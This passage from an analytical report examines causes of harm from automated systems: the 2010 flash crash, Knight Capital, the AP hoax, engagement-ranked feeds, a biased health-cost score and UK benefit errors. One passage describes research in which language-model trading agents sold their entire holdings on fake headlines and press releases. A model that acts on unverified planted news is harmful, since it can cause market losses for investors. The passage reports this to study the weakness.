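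Nanex was right that the algorithm sold most of its contracts after the low, but only just. By the staff's own figures, it sold about 40,000 of the 75,000 after the low and 35,000 before it. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts, including those 35,000, and other long-term investors bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm, the long-term sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. This calculation is too generous to the staff, since some of those buyers came only because the price had fallen, but it does show that the timing doesn't rule out the algorithm as a cause.

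The disagreement about price is harder to settle. The staff wrote that the algorithm ignored price, but Eric Hunsader, Nanex's founder, said in The TRADE's *Mixed signals on 6 May* that it "definitely takes price into consideration". ai-CIO reported that it would not sell below a minimum price. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen later found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Both sides may have been partly right, since a program can choose a careful price for each small order and still keep sending orders as the whole market falls. But if the algorithm stopped whenever the price dropped sharply, the staff's description was wrong on an important point.

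Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, told Nanex in a reply that the sale was only the first in a chain of events. In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), he wrote that there was "no one culprit". The two remarks are compatible, but newspapers mostly reported the first.

### Traders who did what they always did

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the firms that Nanex blamed. They used a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. It identified the account on each side of a trade, information that ordinary traders can't see. From over 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They checked, second by second, how these accounts' holdings changed with the price.

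The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or any other day, and a second group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500. The order to sell 75,000 contracts was far larger than the two groups together were willing to hold.

This resembles the literal-minded machine that Dekker and Woods describe, which keeps doing what worked before its surroundings changed. But it isn't clear that the high-frequency programs lacked any relevant fact. Their owners did not want to hold many contracts, and would have wanted even fewer if they had known that a crash was coming, so better information might have made them sell sooner.

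The paper is not fully independent of the official account. Its four authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the staff based part of their account of the E-mini market on an early version of the paper.

*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) points to a different weakness. Investors can bet on the S&P 500 through the E-mini or through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, *arbitrageurs* buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which spreads the selling across both markets. The paper offers what it calls suggestive evidence that this activity broke down. A large seller in one market could then sell only to buyers in that market, and selling became extremely expensive.

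If they are right, the algorithm lacked information about whether the connection to the stock market was still working, which had little to do with the E-mini's own price or volume. The official account partly conflicts with this explanation. Arbitrage firms told the staff that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY as the E-mini approached its low, and SPY fell by about as much as the E-mini did. The connection may have weakened without breaking.

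### Navinder Sarao

Nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with contributing to it by *spoofing*, or placing orders that one intends to cancel. Sarao placed large orders to sell at prices somewhat above the market, where nobody was likely to accept them. Anyone who saw them in the order book might expect the price to fall and sell too. That selling would lower the price, and Sarao could then buy cheaply and cancel his orders. He allegedly made $850,000 on the day of the crash, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'*. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016.

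This is adversarial exploitation by any definition, but Sarao's guilt doesn't show that he caused the crash. The adversary test is whether it would have happened without his orders. In *The Flash Crash*, a draft paper, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) reconstructed the E-mini order book to the thousandth of a second. In the hour before the crash, offers to sell came to outnumber offers to buy, but only at prices well away from the market, which fits what Sarao was doing. They then checked on a variety of days whether an imbalance that far from the market predicts later prices. They found little or no relationship, and where there was one, the effect was tiny.

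They also built a simulated market in which the chance of a crash depends on how many fast traders are using up liquidity for each long-term investor. In this simulation, a large sale in a nervous market can start a crash without a spoofer. They conclude that Sarao was probably not necessary for the real crash, and that even if he was, neither he nor anybody else could have foreseen it.

The simulation shows that a crash like this one could happen without Sarao, but not that this one would have. His kind of order has no effect in the model because it is too far from the market price to carry useful information. If some firm's program did react to such orders on the day, the model would not capture it, and Aldrich and colleagues admit that nobody can disprove this afterwards. However, the size of his orders is evidence against his being the main cause. A commentary by IHS Markit, a financial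 data company, compares him to a looter during a blackout and cites a figure of $170 million to $200 million for his sell orders, against $4.1 billion for the mutual fund's.

### Applying the other repair tests

A software defect is the easiest cause to set aside. The algorithm's target was 9 percent of trading volume, and the 35,000 contracts it sold between 2:32 and 2:45 were about 8 percent of the volume CME Group recorded in that period. The staff and Nanex disagree about what the algorithm's instructions were, but neither says that it broke them. This comparison is only a rough check, because outside analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that traded that day.

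The information test must be applied to each missing fact separately, as in the Cruise case. The exchange was broadcasting the price and the quantities on offer throughout. If the staff are right about the algorithm, sending it these figures would not have changed its behavior, because none of its rules used them.

The make-up of the volume is a better candidate, because one could correct the volume figure without changing the algorithm's rule. High-frequency traders accounted for about a third of the volume. If the figure had excluded their share, the algorithm would have sold perhaps 23,000 contracts before the low, rather than 35,000. Nobody can say whether that would have been slow enough. The seller also could not have known the high-frequency traders' share, because the exchange keeps traders' identities secret. Kirilenko and colleagues could work it out only because they had the regulator's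 data.

Some traders may also not have known how old the prices were. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew. Once it reached 90 seconds, the reports were labeled as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders who saw stale prices without a label might reasonably have stopped buying. But fast trading could also have caused the delays, and Aldrich and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The CFTC and SEC staff did not think delays in market data were the primary factor.

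The objective test requires giving the algorithm a different instruction, which is only possible in a simulation. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models a seller much like Waddell & Reed's algorithm. Whether a crash occurs depends critically on the share of volume the seller may take and how often it places orders. A gentler instruction could therefore have prevented the crash, at least in the model. Removing the fast traders can also prevent crashes. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), another simulation, flash crashes don't occur when every trader is slow.

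These results suggest that the two factors the staff and Nanex argued about may both have been necessary. But simulated traders follow invented rules, so neither model can show what real firms would have done that afternoon.

### Ignorance, a wrong objective or a choice?

The price was available to anyone with a connection to the exchange, so it would be odd to say that Waddell & Reed's algorithm failed because it didn't have that information. If the algorithm didn't use it, that was because somebody had chosen a rule that left it out. This is like the payment program's failure to use the sick note, which counted as a misspecified rule.

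The company could instead have asked a broker to find buyers for the whole block, entered orders by hand, or used an algorithm that took account of price. It had combined manual orders with such an algorithm for its earlier sale. This suggests that the company knew how to sell slowly and carefully, and normally preferred to do so.

The TRADE raises the possibility that the trader picked a setting that would have been fine on an ordinary day and misjudged how it would work on this one. It also notes that the fund company and its broker would normally both have had staff watching the order, and asks why nobody intervened. If the trader did misjudge the setting, the algorithm had a bad rule because the person who chose it lacked knowledge. The trader wouldn't have been missing a hidden fact, since anybody could see that the market was in trouble.

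The company may instead have wanted to sell fast and been willing to accept a poor price, which can make sense if a seller expects prices to keep falling. The algorithm would then have done what its principals wanted, and most of the harm would have fallen on other people. None of the four causes describes this well, because the objective would have matched the principals' wishes, and knowing more about other investors' losses might not have changed it. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such a sale can be extremely costly for the seller, which makes this explanation less likely, but a company can accept a risk and regret it later.

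*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) describes a mathematical model of traders who may be wrong about how their own orders affect prices. In the model, a small crash can begin because traders have inaccurate beliefs, are slow to correct them, or are willing to take risks. The first two causes are ignorance and the third is a preference. All three can lead to the same fall in price, so the cause can't be identified from the crash alone.

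On the available evidence, the algorithm is best described as a misspecified rule that probably resulted from somebody misjudging the market. Missing context describes only the narrower problem that the volume figure didn't show who was trading.

Taking price into account does not always fix the problem, either. Many small investors had left *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough. These orders depend entirely on price, and they worsened the falls in individual shares. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, found a similar effect with large language models. They simulated a crash as large as the one in 2010 and added 400 trading programs that imitated a language model's decisions when it sold in response to falling prices. This deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent.

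### Knight Capital

A much clearer case of a software defect came two years later. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to exchanges, but a technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight had since abandoned. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on that function.

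That function was supposed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's order, then stop. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, and the old function no longer received the count. It therefore kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The failure clearly passes the repair test, because copying the right code to the eighth server would have prevented all of it. But it also passes the information test, because the router would have stopped if it had received the count of shares it had already bought or sold. The router's lack of that count was a step between the defect and the loss, as the missing fact was when the benefits office's import crashed.

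Knight had no automatic check to make up for this. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Before the market opened, the system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

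### An old story and a hoax

On 8 September 2008 shares in United Airlines' parent company fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes because of a newspaper article about its bankruptcy. The article was genuine, but it was from December 2002, and the airline had left bankruptcy in 2006. A link to it had appeared in a list of popular stories on a Florida newspaper's website. Google's news program found it there and treated it as new because the page showed no original date. An employee of an investment research firm then found it through a search and posted a summary on Bloomberg's financial news service. The shares recovered most of their value once people realised the mistake, and closed about 11 percent down.

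Of the trading failures, this is the best candidate for context ignorance. The article was accurate when it appeared, nobody had tampered with it, and a trader would still endorse the rule of selling shares in an airline that has just gone bankrupt. Adding only the date removes the reason to sell. But Google and the newspaper's owner blamed each other, and a news program's treating an undated page as new could be considered a defect. It is also unclear how much of the selling was automatic, and at least one person passed the story on without noticing its age.

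The hoax of 23 April 2013 looked much like the United case to anyone trading on it. Hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value, then recovered within minutes after the agency and the White House denied the story. The adversary test succeeds because there would have been no false report without the hackers. The information test also succeeds because anyone who knew the account had been hacked would have ignored the post. The hackers caused this ignorance deliberately, whereas it was accidental in the United case.

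Trading programs that read the news can still be fooled by fake headlines and press releases. Wang and Saxena gave three current language models a fake headline and, separately, the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold their entire holding each time. None of the 15 published designs for such programs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes both recording where the news came from and checking it against another source before trading.

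## What caused the harms of automated ranking?

A trading program that sells on a fake headline has no information about where the headline came from. The systems that decide which headlines people see often lack the same information. Social media feeds, search results and a hospital's list of patients for extra care are all rankings. Unlike a market, a ranking can be rerun, so an investigator with the data can put the same items through a changed formula and see what order comes out.

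### From candidates to a sorted list

A feed starts with *candidates*, the posts it could show a user. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to respond in various ways. The system multiplies each probability p by a weight w, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

score = Σ w × p

In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten types of response to a tweet, including retweeting, replying and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

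The weights given to likes and comments can determine which post a user sees first. Suppose a feed can show a woman either a recipe or a rumour that newcomers have poisoned the town's water. She has a 20 percent chance of liking the recipe and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it. For the rumour, both chances are 5 percent. If a like and a comment count equally, the recipe scores 0.21 and the rumour 0.10. If a comment counts as five likes, the recipe scores 0.25 and the rumour 0.30, so she sees the rumour first.

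Neither score depends on whether the rumour is true or whether her comment would call it a lie. In Jackson's terms, likes and comments are shared phenomena, while what she believes afterwards and what her neighbours do to the newcomers are private to the environment. Even a plain list of popular stories can do harm this way, as one did when it revived the old United Airlines article.

Platforms can add some context with *classifiers*, programs that label posts as, for example, hate speech or misinformation. The feed can then lower the score of a labelled post. But a classifier helps only with the languages and subjects it covers.

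### A health score that predicted cost

The clearest test of a ranking objective comes from medicine. American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so software ranks patients by predicted need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

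The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a ranking without this gap, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

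The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, as its designers had specified, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill many Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

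They then trained three new programs on the same records by the same method, changing only the *label*, the outcome a program learns to predict. "Avoidable" costs here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
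| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the label combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

This is very close to an ideal repair test for objective misspecification. It also counts against context ignorance as the cause, because the program's input was insurance claims that already listed diagnoses and medications. The program used this information to predict spending.

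The diagnosis depends on what the health systems wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programs exist partly to save money, and a health system that cared only about total spending would have had the right label. The manufacturer's willingness to try a new label suggests that it didn't see its product as only a tool for managing spending. The label also relied on a false domain assumption, that people who cost more need more care. So the designers lacked knowledge even though the software had the relevant data.

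Doctors supplied little of the judgement the score lacked, although they had extra information about the patients referred to them. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the program. Choosing patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9 percent. People who review a score may still follow it even when they have the right information.

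The better label, a count of recorded illnesses, still doesn't remove all the ignorance. It will miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, and some of the barriers that reduce spending also keep people from getting a diagnosis.

### Facebook's change of goal

Facebook has had failures that fit each of the four causes. Outsiders have to judge them mostly from leaked documents and the company's statements, which are weaker evidence than a rerun would be.

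The objective changed in January 2018, and the public record of the new requirement is unusually clear. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that he was giving his product teams the new goal of helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The specification was a points system, which The Wall Street Journal described in September 2021 from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a "significant" comment thirty. But people also write long comments when they are furious. Facebook's researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change was pushing them towards more negative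 posts.

The best evidence that the weights mattered is a later change to one of them. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry emoji as five likes, then cut its weight to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Facebook changed one number in the objective and left the posts and users alone, so the change resembles the experiment on the health score, although only a summary of the results is public.

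Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before its platform existed. Both points can be true even if the new weights put more angry posts in people's feeds.

### The ranking fault

The defect became public on 31 March 2022, when The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) described an internal report on a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks" over six months. Facebook had a system for moving misinformation and other objectionable posts down the feed, but according to Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), posts that should have moved down got a boost of as much as 30 percent.

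Futurism reported that Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, said engineers had "traced the root cause to a software bug" and fixed it. According to TechHQ, he also said that the account had "vastly overstated" the bug and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content.

The attribution is fairly secure, because it came from people with access to the code and the feed was doing the opposite of what they had built it to do. The size of the harm is much less certain, because "half of all views" refers to views at some risk, and most of those viewers may have seen nothing objectionable.

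Protocol dates the bug to 2019, but employees first noticed its effects in October 2021. Either it had been promoting bad posts all along without anyone noticing, or it did little for two years until something else changed, in which case the bug was only one of the causes.

Missing information does not explain this failure well. Facebook already had verdicts from outside fact-checkers marking some of the posts as questionable, but the code that was supposed to act on those verdicts was faulty.

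### Troll farms

*Troll farms* are organised groups that post provocative or false material for money or political influence. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook, finished an internal report on them, which MIT Technology Review obtained two years later. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) reported that the farms were reaching that many Americans monthly. According to a summary by the University of Sydney, they worked mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia and ran Facebook's most popular pages for Christian and Black American content. They copied much of that content from elsewhere on the site, where it had already done well, and posted it as their own.

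This fits adversarial exploitation even if the farms mostly wanted advertising money. It also clearly passes the adversary test, because without the farms there would have been no troll-farm audience.

But a different repair, showing the farms' pages only to their followers, might have removed most of that audience. Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), a blog that quotes the magazine's article, reports that 75 percent of the people reached had never followed any of the pages. Facebook's recommendations had put the posts in their feeds. With this repair, the farms would have reached about 35 million people instead of 140 million, though this is a rough estimate because some of the others might have seen the posts through friends.

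The magazine blamed the platform's "engagement-hungry algorithm" more than users' choices, in a passage reposted on Iroon's *Cartoon by Tomas*. This seems right as an explanation of the farms' success. People really did respond to their posts, so the farms did not have to distort the ranking model's predictions of engagement. They lied about who was behind the pages, which the score didn't measure. The farms are still to blame for that deception, but the platform should also examine the ranking system that rewarded them.

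Facebook said it was already investigating the farms when Allen wrote his report, and had since created teams and policies to deal with them. The magazine found five of the pages still active shortly before it published.

### Burmese, Amharic and Oromo

The argument that missing context caused harm is based on languages that Facebook's reviewers and software covered badly. Reuters reported in August 2018 that in early 2015, only two people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. The site's translation tool turned a Burmese post urging people to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. Many phones in Myanmar also stored Burmese text in Zawgyi, a format that differs from the international standard, so Facebook's software could receive the same word as two different strings of characters.

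Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate in Myanmar. In November 2018, Facebook published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

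The problem extended beyond Myanmar. In October 2021, Reuters reported from leaked documents that Facebook had no classifier in 2020 for misinformation in Burmese, and none for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. War broke out in northern Ethiopia in November 2020. Facebook responded that native speakers were reviewing posts in more than 70 languages.

Unlike the simplest benefits program, Facebook's system already had a rule for using the missing fact. It removed or demoted posts that it identified as hate speech, and in English it could often identify them automatically. The same rule applied to posts in Amharic, but the software had no hate speech labels to act on. The company also repeatedly endorsed the rule in public.

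This is still a comparison between languages, not between the same feed with and without a classifier, and classifiers miss things even in English. Other causes were present too. Myanmar's military ran pages under false identities, which Facebook took down in 2018. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that ranking for engagement had actively promoted posts against the Rohingya. If so, changing the ranking objective might have prevented some of the same harm as adding classifiers.

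### Ranking by what users say they want

Outside researchers have found ways to change a platform's feed without the company's help. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top ten tweets from two versions of each person's feed, one ranked by Twitter and one listing the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

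The team measured the differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about that side (0.17). They liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but liked the political ones less (0.18).

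The team then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person, with the ones each person said they wanted to see at the top. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranking. The third feed changed the objective from getting responses to showing people what they say they want, but it also used survey answers that Twitter's system didn't have. Platforms rarely collect such answers, so a company that adopted the new objective would also have to gather new information.

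The new objective was also flawed. Hostility fell mainly because people had filtered out attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The tweets in this feed and in Twitter's did not differ significantly in how they made people feel about either side. Following users' wishes is one possible objective, but a public that wants less hatred might prefer another. The feed was also simulated, with very few tweets to choose from.

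### Reranking by what posts say

A later experiment changed what people saw as they used the site. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

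Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and hostility towards the other party's supporters, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

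Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. But both intervals come close to zero, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted. People also reported about 5 points less anger, on a 100-point scale, while using the feed with fewer flagged posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Time on the site, reposts and likes did not change significantly.

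The extension both added knowledge and changed the objective. It used a language model to label each post by its meaning, and a new rule to push some posts down based on those labels. As in Case B, neither the labels nor the rule would have changed the feed alone.

A different experiment could separate them by giving the labels to X's own ranking model without changing its objective. The model could then use the labels only to predict engagement. The results suggest that this would change little, since flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts did. X's model may also have already detected hostility in some form, but outsiders can't check this.

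*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), an earlier laboratory study by some of the same researchers, treats the method as a change of objective. Moving such posts down reduced partisan animosity by a quarter of a standard deviation compared with an engagement-ranked feed. But the result was not measurably different from that of a chronological feed, which requires no judgement about what a post means. So in that setting, dropping the engagement objective may have accounted for much of the reduction.

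Evidence from real feeds suggests the opposite. When researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 election, they found no effect on polarization. The X experiment tested a different repair, although Science Media Centre Spain (2025) describes it as contradicting that research. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective but still shows recent hostile posts from people the user follows, whereas the extension dealt with those posts directly.

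### What the company knew

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the word "ignorance", because Facebook knew that its ranking software could not interpret posts in Amharic. On this view, the missing information explains how the software behaved, but the people who decided to run it anyway caused the harm.

The objection is a good one, but what people at Facebook knew differed from case to case. In the case of languages, they knew the system couldn't read some of them, but they didn't know what the posts said. No executive had a list of the Burmese posts that called for killings. Somebody would have had to hire readers or build a classifier to find them, so the information repair was still necessary. The company's awareness changes the blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, because people who give a machine authority over a country's news while knowing that it can't read the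 language should expect to bear some responsibility. Facebook could also have reduced the machine's authority, for example by limiting how far it spread posts it couldn't classify.

Facebook already had the facts about the troll farms. Allen had identified the pages and where their owners worked. He left that month, and according to the former employee who supplied his report, one reason was that managers had "effectively ignored" his research. Telling Facebook who ran the pages would not have fixed that. The ranking system may have lacked the information, but only because nobody passed it on or acted on it directly. By contrast, the manufacturer of the health score began testing a new label after outsiders showed it what the old one did.

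The objection is hardest to answer for the 2018 change, which seemed the plainest case of a bad objective. According to documents described by the Journal, Facebook staff proposed giving less weight to posts they expected people to reshare. Zuckerberg accepted this for political and health posts. In April 2020 an employee recorded that Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to everything if that would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions", as the points system counted them. After those discussions, it is harder to say that Facebook had written down something different from what it wanted, because its chief executive had seen an alternative and preferred to keep the points.

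## What caused the wrongful decisions in automated benefits?

The evidence on government benefit systems is better than Facebook's leaked documents because courts, auditors and public inquiries can demand records. These investigators have examined several real cases like the hypothetical benefits office, and they often learned what officials wanted and knew.

### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, including people with jobs. Every month a computer takes the claimant's maximum award and deducts a share of their earnings (63 percent at the time of the case below). Parents and some people with health conditions can earn a fixed sum, the *work allowance*, before the deduction begins. Each month, called an *assessment period*, runs from the date of the original claim. Employers report wages to the tax authority,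 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which passes them to the Department for Work and Pensions.

The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) concerns four single mothers who sometimes had two paydays in one assessment period. Suppose a woman's employer pays her on the last day of each month, and her assessment periods start on the same day. In 2018, she would have received her May wages on Thursday 31 May. Because 30 June was a Saturday, her employer would have paid her June wages on Friday 29 June. Both paydays would have fallen in the period from 31 May to 29 June, leaving none in the next period.

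The dates and the 2018 work allowance of £192 come from the judgment. If we suppose a monthly wage of £800 and a maximum award of £900, the award for a period with one wage is 900 − 0.63 × (800 − 192) = £516.96, which is very different from the awards she actually gets.

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May to 29 June | £1,600 | £12.96 |
| 30 June to 30 July | £0 | £900.00 |
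| Both periods | £1,600 | £912.96 |
| Both periods, with one wage in each | £1,600 | £1,033.92 |

She loses £120.96, which is 63 percent of the £192 allowance, because she has no wages in the second period to apply it to. This would have happened four times in 2018, costing her about £484 in total. That fits the evidence of Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, who put her loss at £500 a year.

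The monthly swings in benefit payments did more immediate damage. Claire Woods, who worked for a county council, got £913.76 for a period with one wage payment and £64.91 for a period with two. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and had to use a food bank.

HMRC's guidance told employers who paid early to report the agreed payday anyway, and the department seems to have assumed in its evidence that they did. Had they done so, some claimants' wages would have been counted in the right periods without any change to the computer, so those cases pass the information test. But Ms Woods needed a different rule, because her agreed payday was the last working day of the month and even an accurate report could have put two wages in one period.

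The courts disagreed about what caused the failure because they interpreted a few words of the regulations differently; the computer and the claimants' wages were the same throughout. In 2019 the Divisional Court held that the regulations already required an adjustment, because they say the calculation is "to be based on" the amounts received. On that reading, the computer was not doing what the regulations required, which is close to a software defect. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading "with some reluctance", partly because Parliament had meant the calculation to be automatic. It held instead that refusing to add an exception was irrational and therefore unlawful, which means the program had correctly followed a bad rule.

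The problem seems to have begun as an oversight. Nothing in the policy papers from 2011 and 2012 shows that officials told the minister about wages paid early. The minister had wanted people with monthly wages to be able to align their assessment period with their payday, but officials dropped the idea after further work. By the time of the hearing, the department knew about the problem and had decided not to fix it. Possibly 85,000 claimants were affected. The department argued that automating a solution would cost at least £7.35 million and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose replied that weekends are predictable, and that a program could be made to recognise two roughly equal wages in one period.

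Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives. To fix the problem, the government laid regulations in October 2020 that let it move a wage to a different assessment period, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*. When an MP asked about compensation for money already lost, the government replied that the remedy would apply to future cases, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020).

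### Flying out of Belfast

HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom, but some keep claiming after they move abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find them. The Home Office compared a list of claimants with passenger details that airlines collect before departure, and gave HMRC the names of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. HMRC suspended their payments at once and asked them to prove where they lived. By October 2025 it had done this to 23,794 claimants.

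HMRC knew the travel records had gaps. The records showed intended journeys, so a person who cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left the country. They also covered only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* reported a version of this problem specific to Northern Ireland, where a family could leave from Belfast, fly back to Dublin and drive home. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* explains that there are no routine passport checks at the Irish land border, so the government has no record of the return. HMRC should have taken warning from a 2024 pilot, which flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland although only 28 of them had emigrated, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud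 system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. The same article counted 346 Northern Irish families in the full rollout, but the National Audit Office later gave a figure of around 800. The Detail reported the error rate in *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted*.

No British database recorded the drive from Dublin, but HMRC's own payroll tax records showed whether the claimant was still working in the United Kingdom. In the pilot, experienced staff had checked those records first and removed 12 percent of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It decided the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the payments had stopped.

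HMRC says that it used no automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend. Human approval was supposed to supply the facts that a narrow system lacks, but nobody had given the staff the missing fact either.

At the end of October HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check and restored 5,327 payments. By April 2026 it had accepted 14,156 of the claimants as eligible, or 59 percent, including those 5,327. It had found 9,010 ineligible, and 628 cases were still open. HMRC could therefore have avoided more than a third of the wrongful suspensions by using one fact it already held. This is about as close as real events come to a test of whether missing information caused the errors, because the procedure already had a rule to keep paying when there was evidence of residence. However, the simplified check was less strict than the pilot's, so a few of the 5,327 may in fact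 have moved away.

Changing the rule would have helped too. Since March 2026, HMRC has written to people and given them at least a month to answer before suspending benefits. In 2025, that would have protected everyone who replied in time, even with the same defective travel records. As in Case A, the two repairs would have prevented some of the same wrongful suspensions.

HMRC's recorded reasons for stopping payments first included a belief about how many people were ineligible and a judgment about how much harm a wrongful suspension would do. In the pilot, 61 percent of enquiries had ended with a finding of ineligibility, which HMRC took as support for immediate suspension. At that rate, suspending everyone makes sense if a wrongful suspension is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a rightful one is good (0.61/0.39). At the rollout's lower rate, the limit is about 0.6 times. HMRC had measured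 the pilot's rate after the payroll check, and then it removed the check. Some of the fall in the rate may also come from its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. In its assessment beforehand, HMRC expected only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people.

The rollout searched five years of travel instead of twelve months, which brought in claims for children who had not been born at the time of the trip. This resembled a defect, since nobody had planned it and HMRC noticed only afterwards. But the data-sharing agreement allowed it, so it is hard to say which specification it broke.

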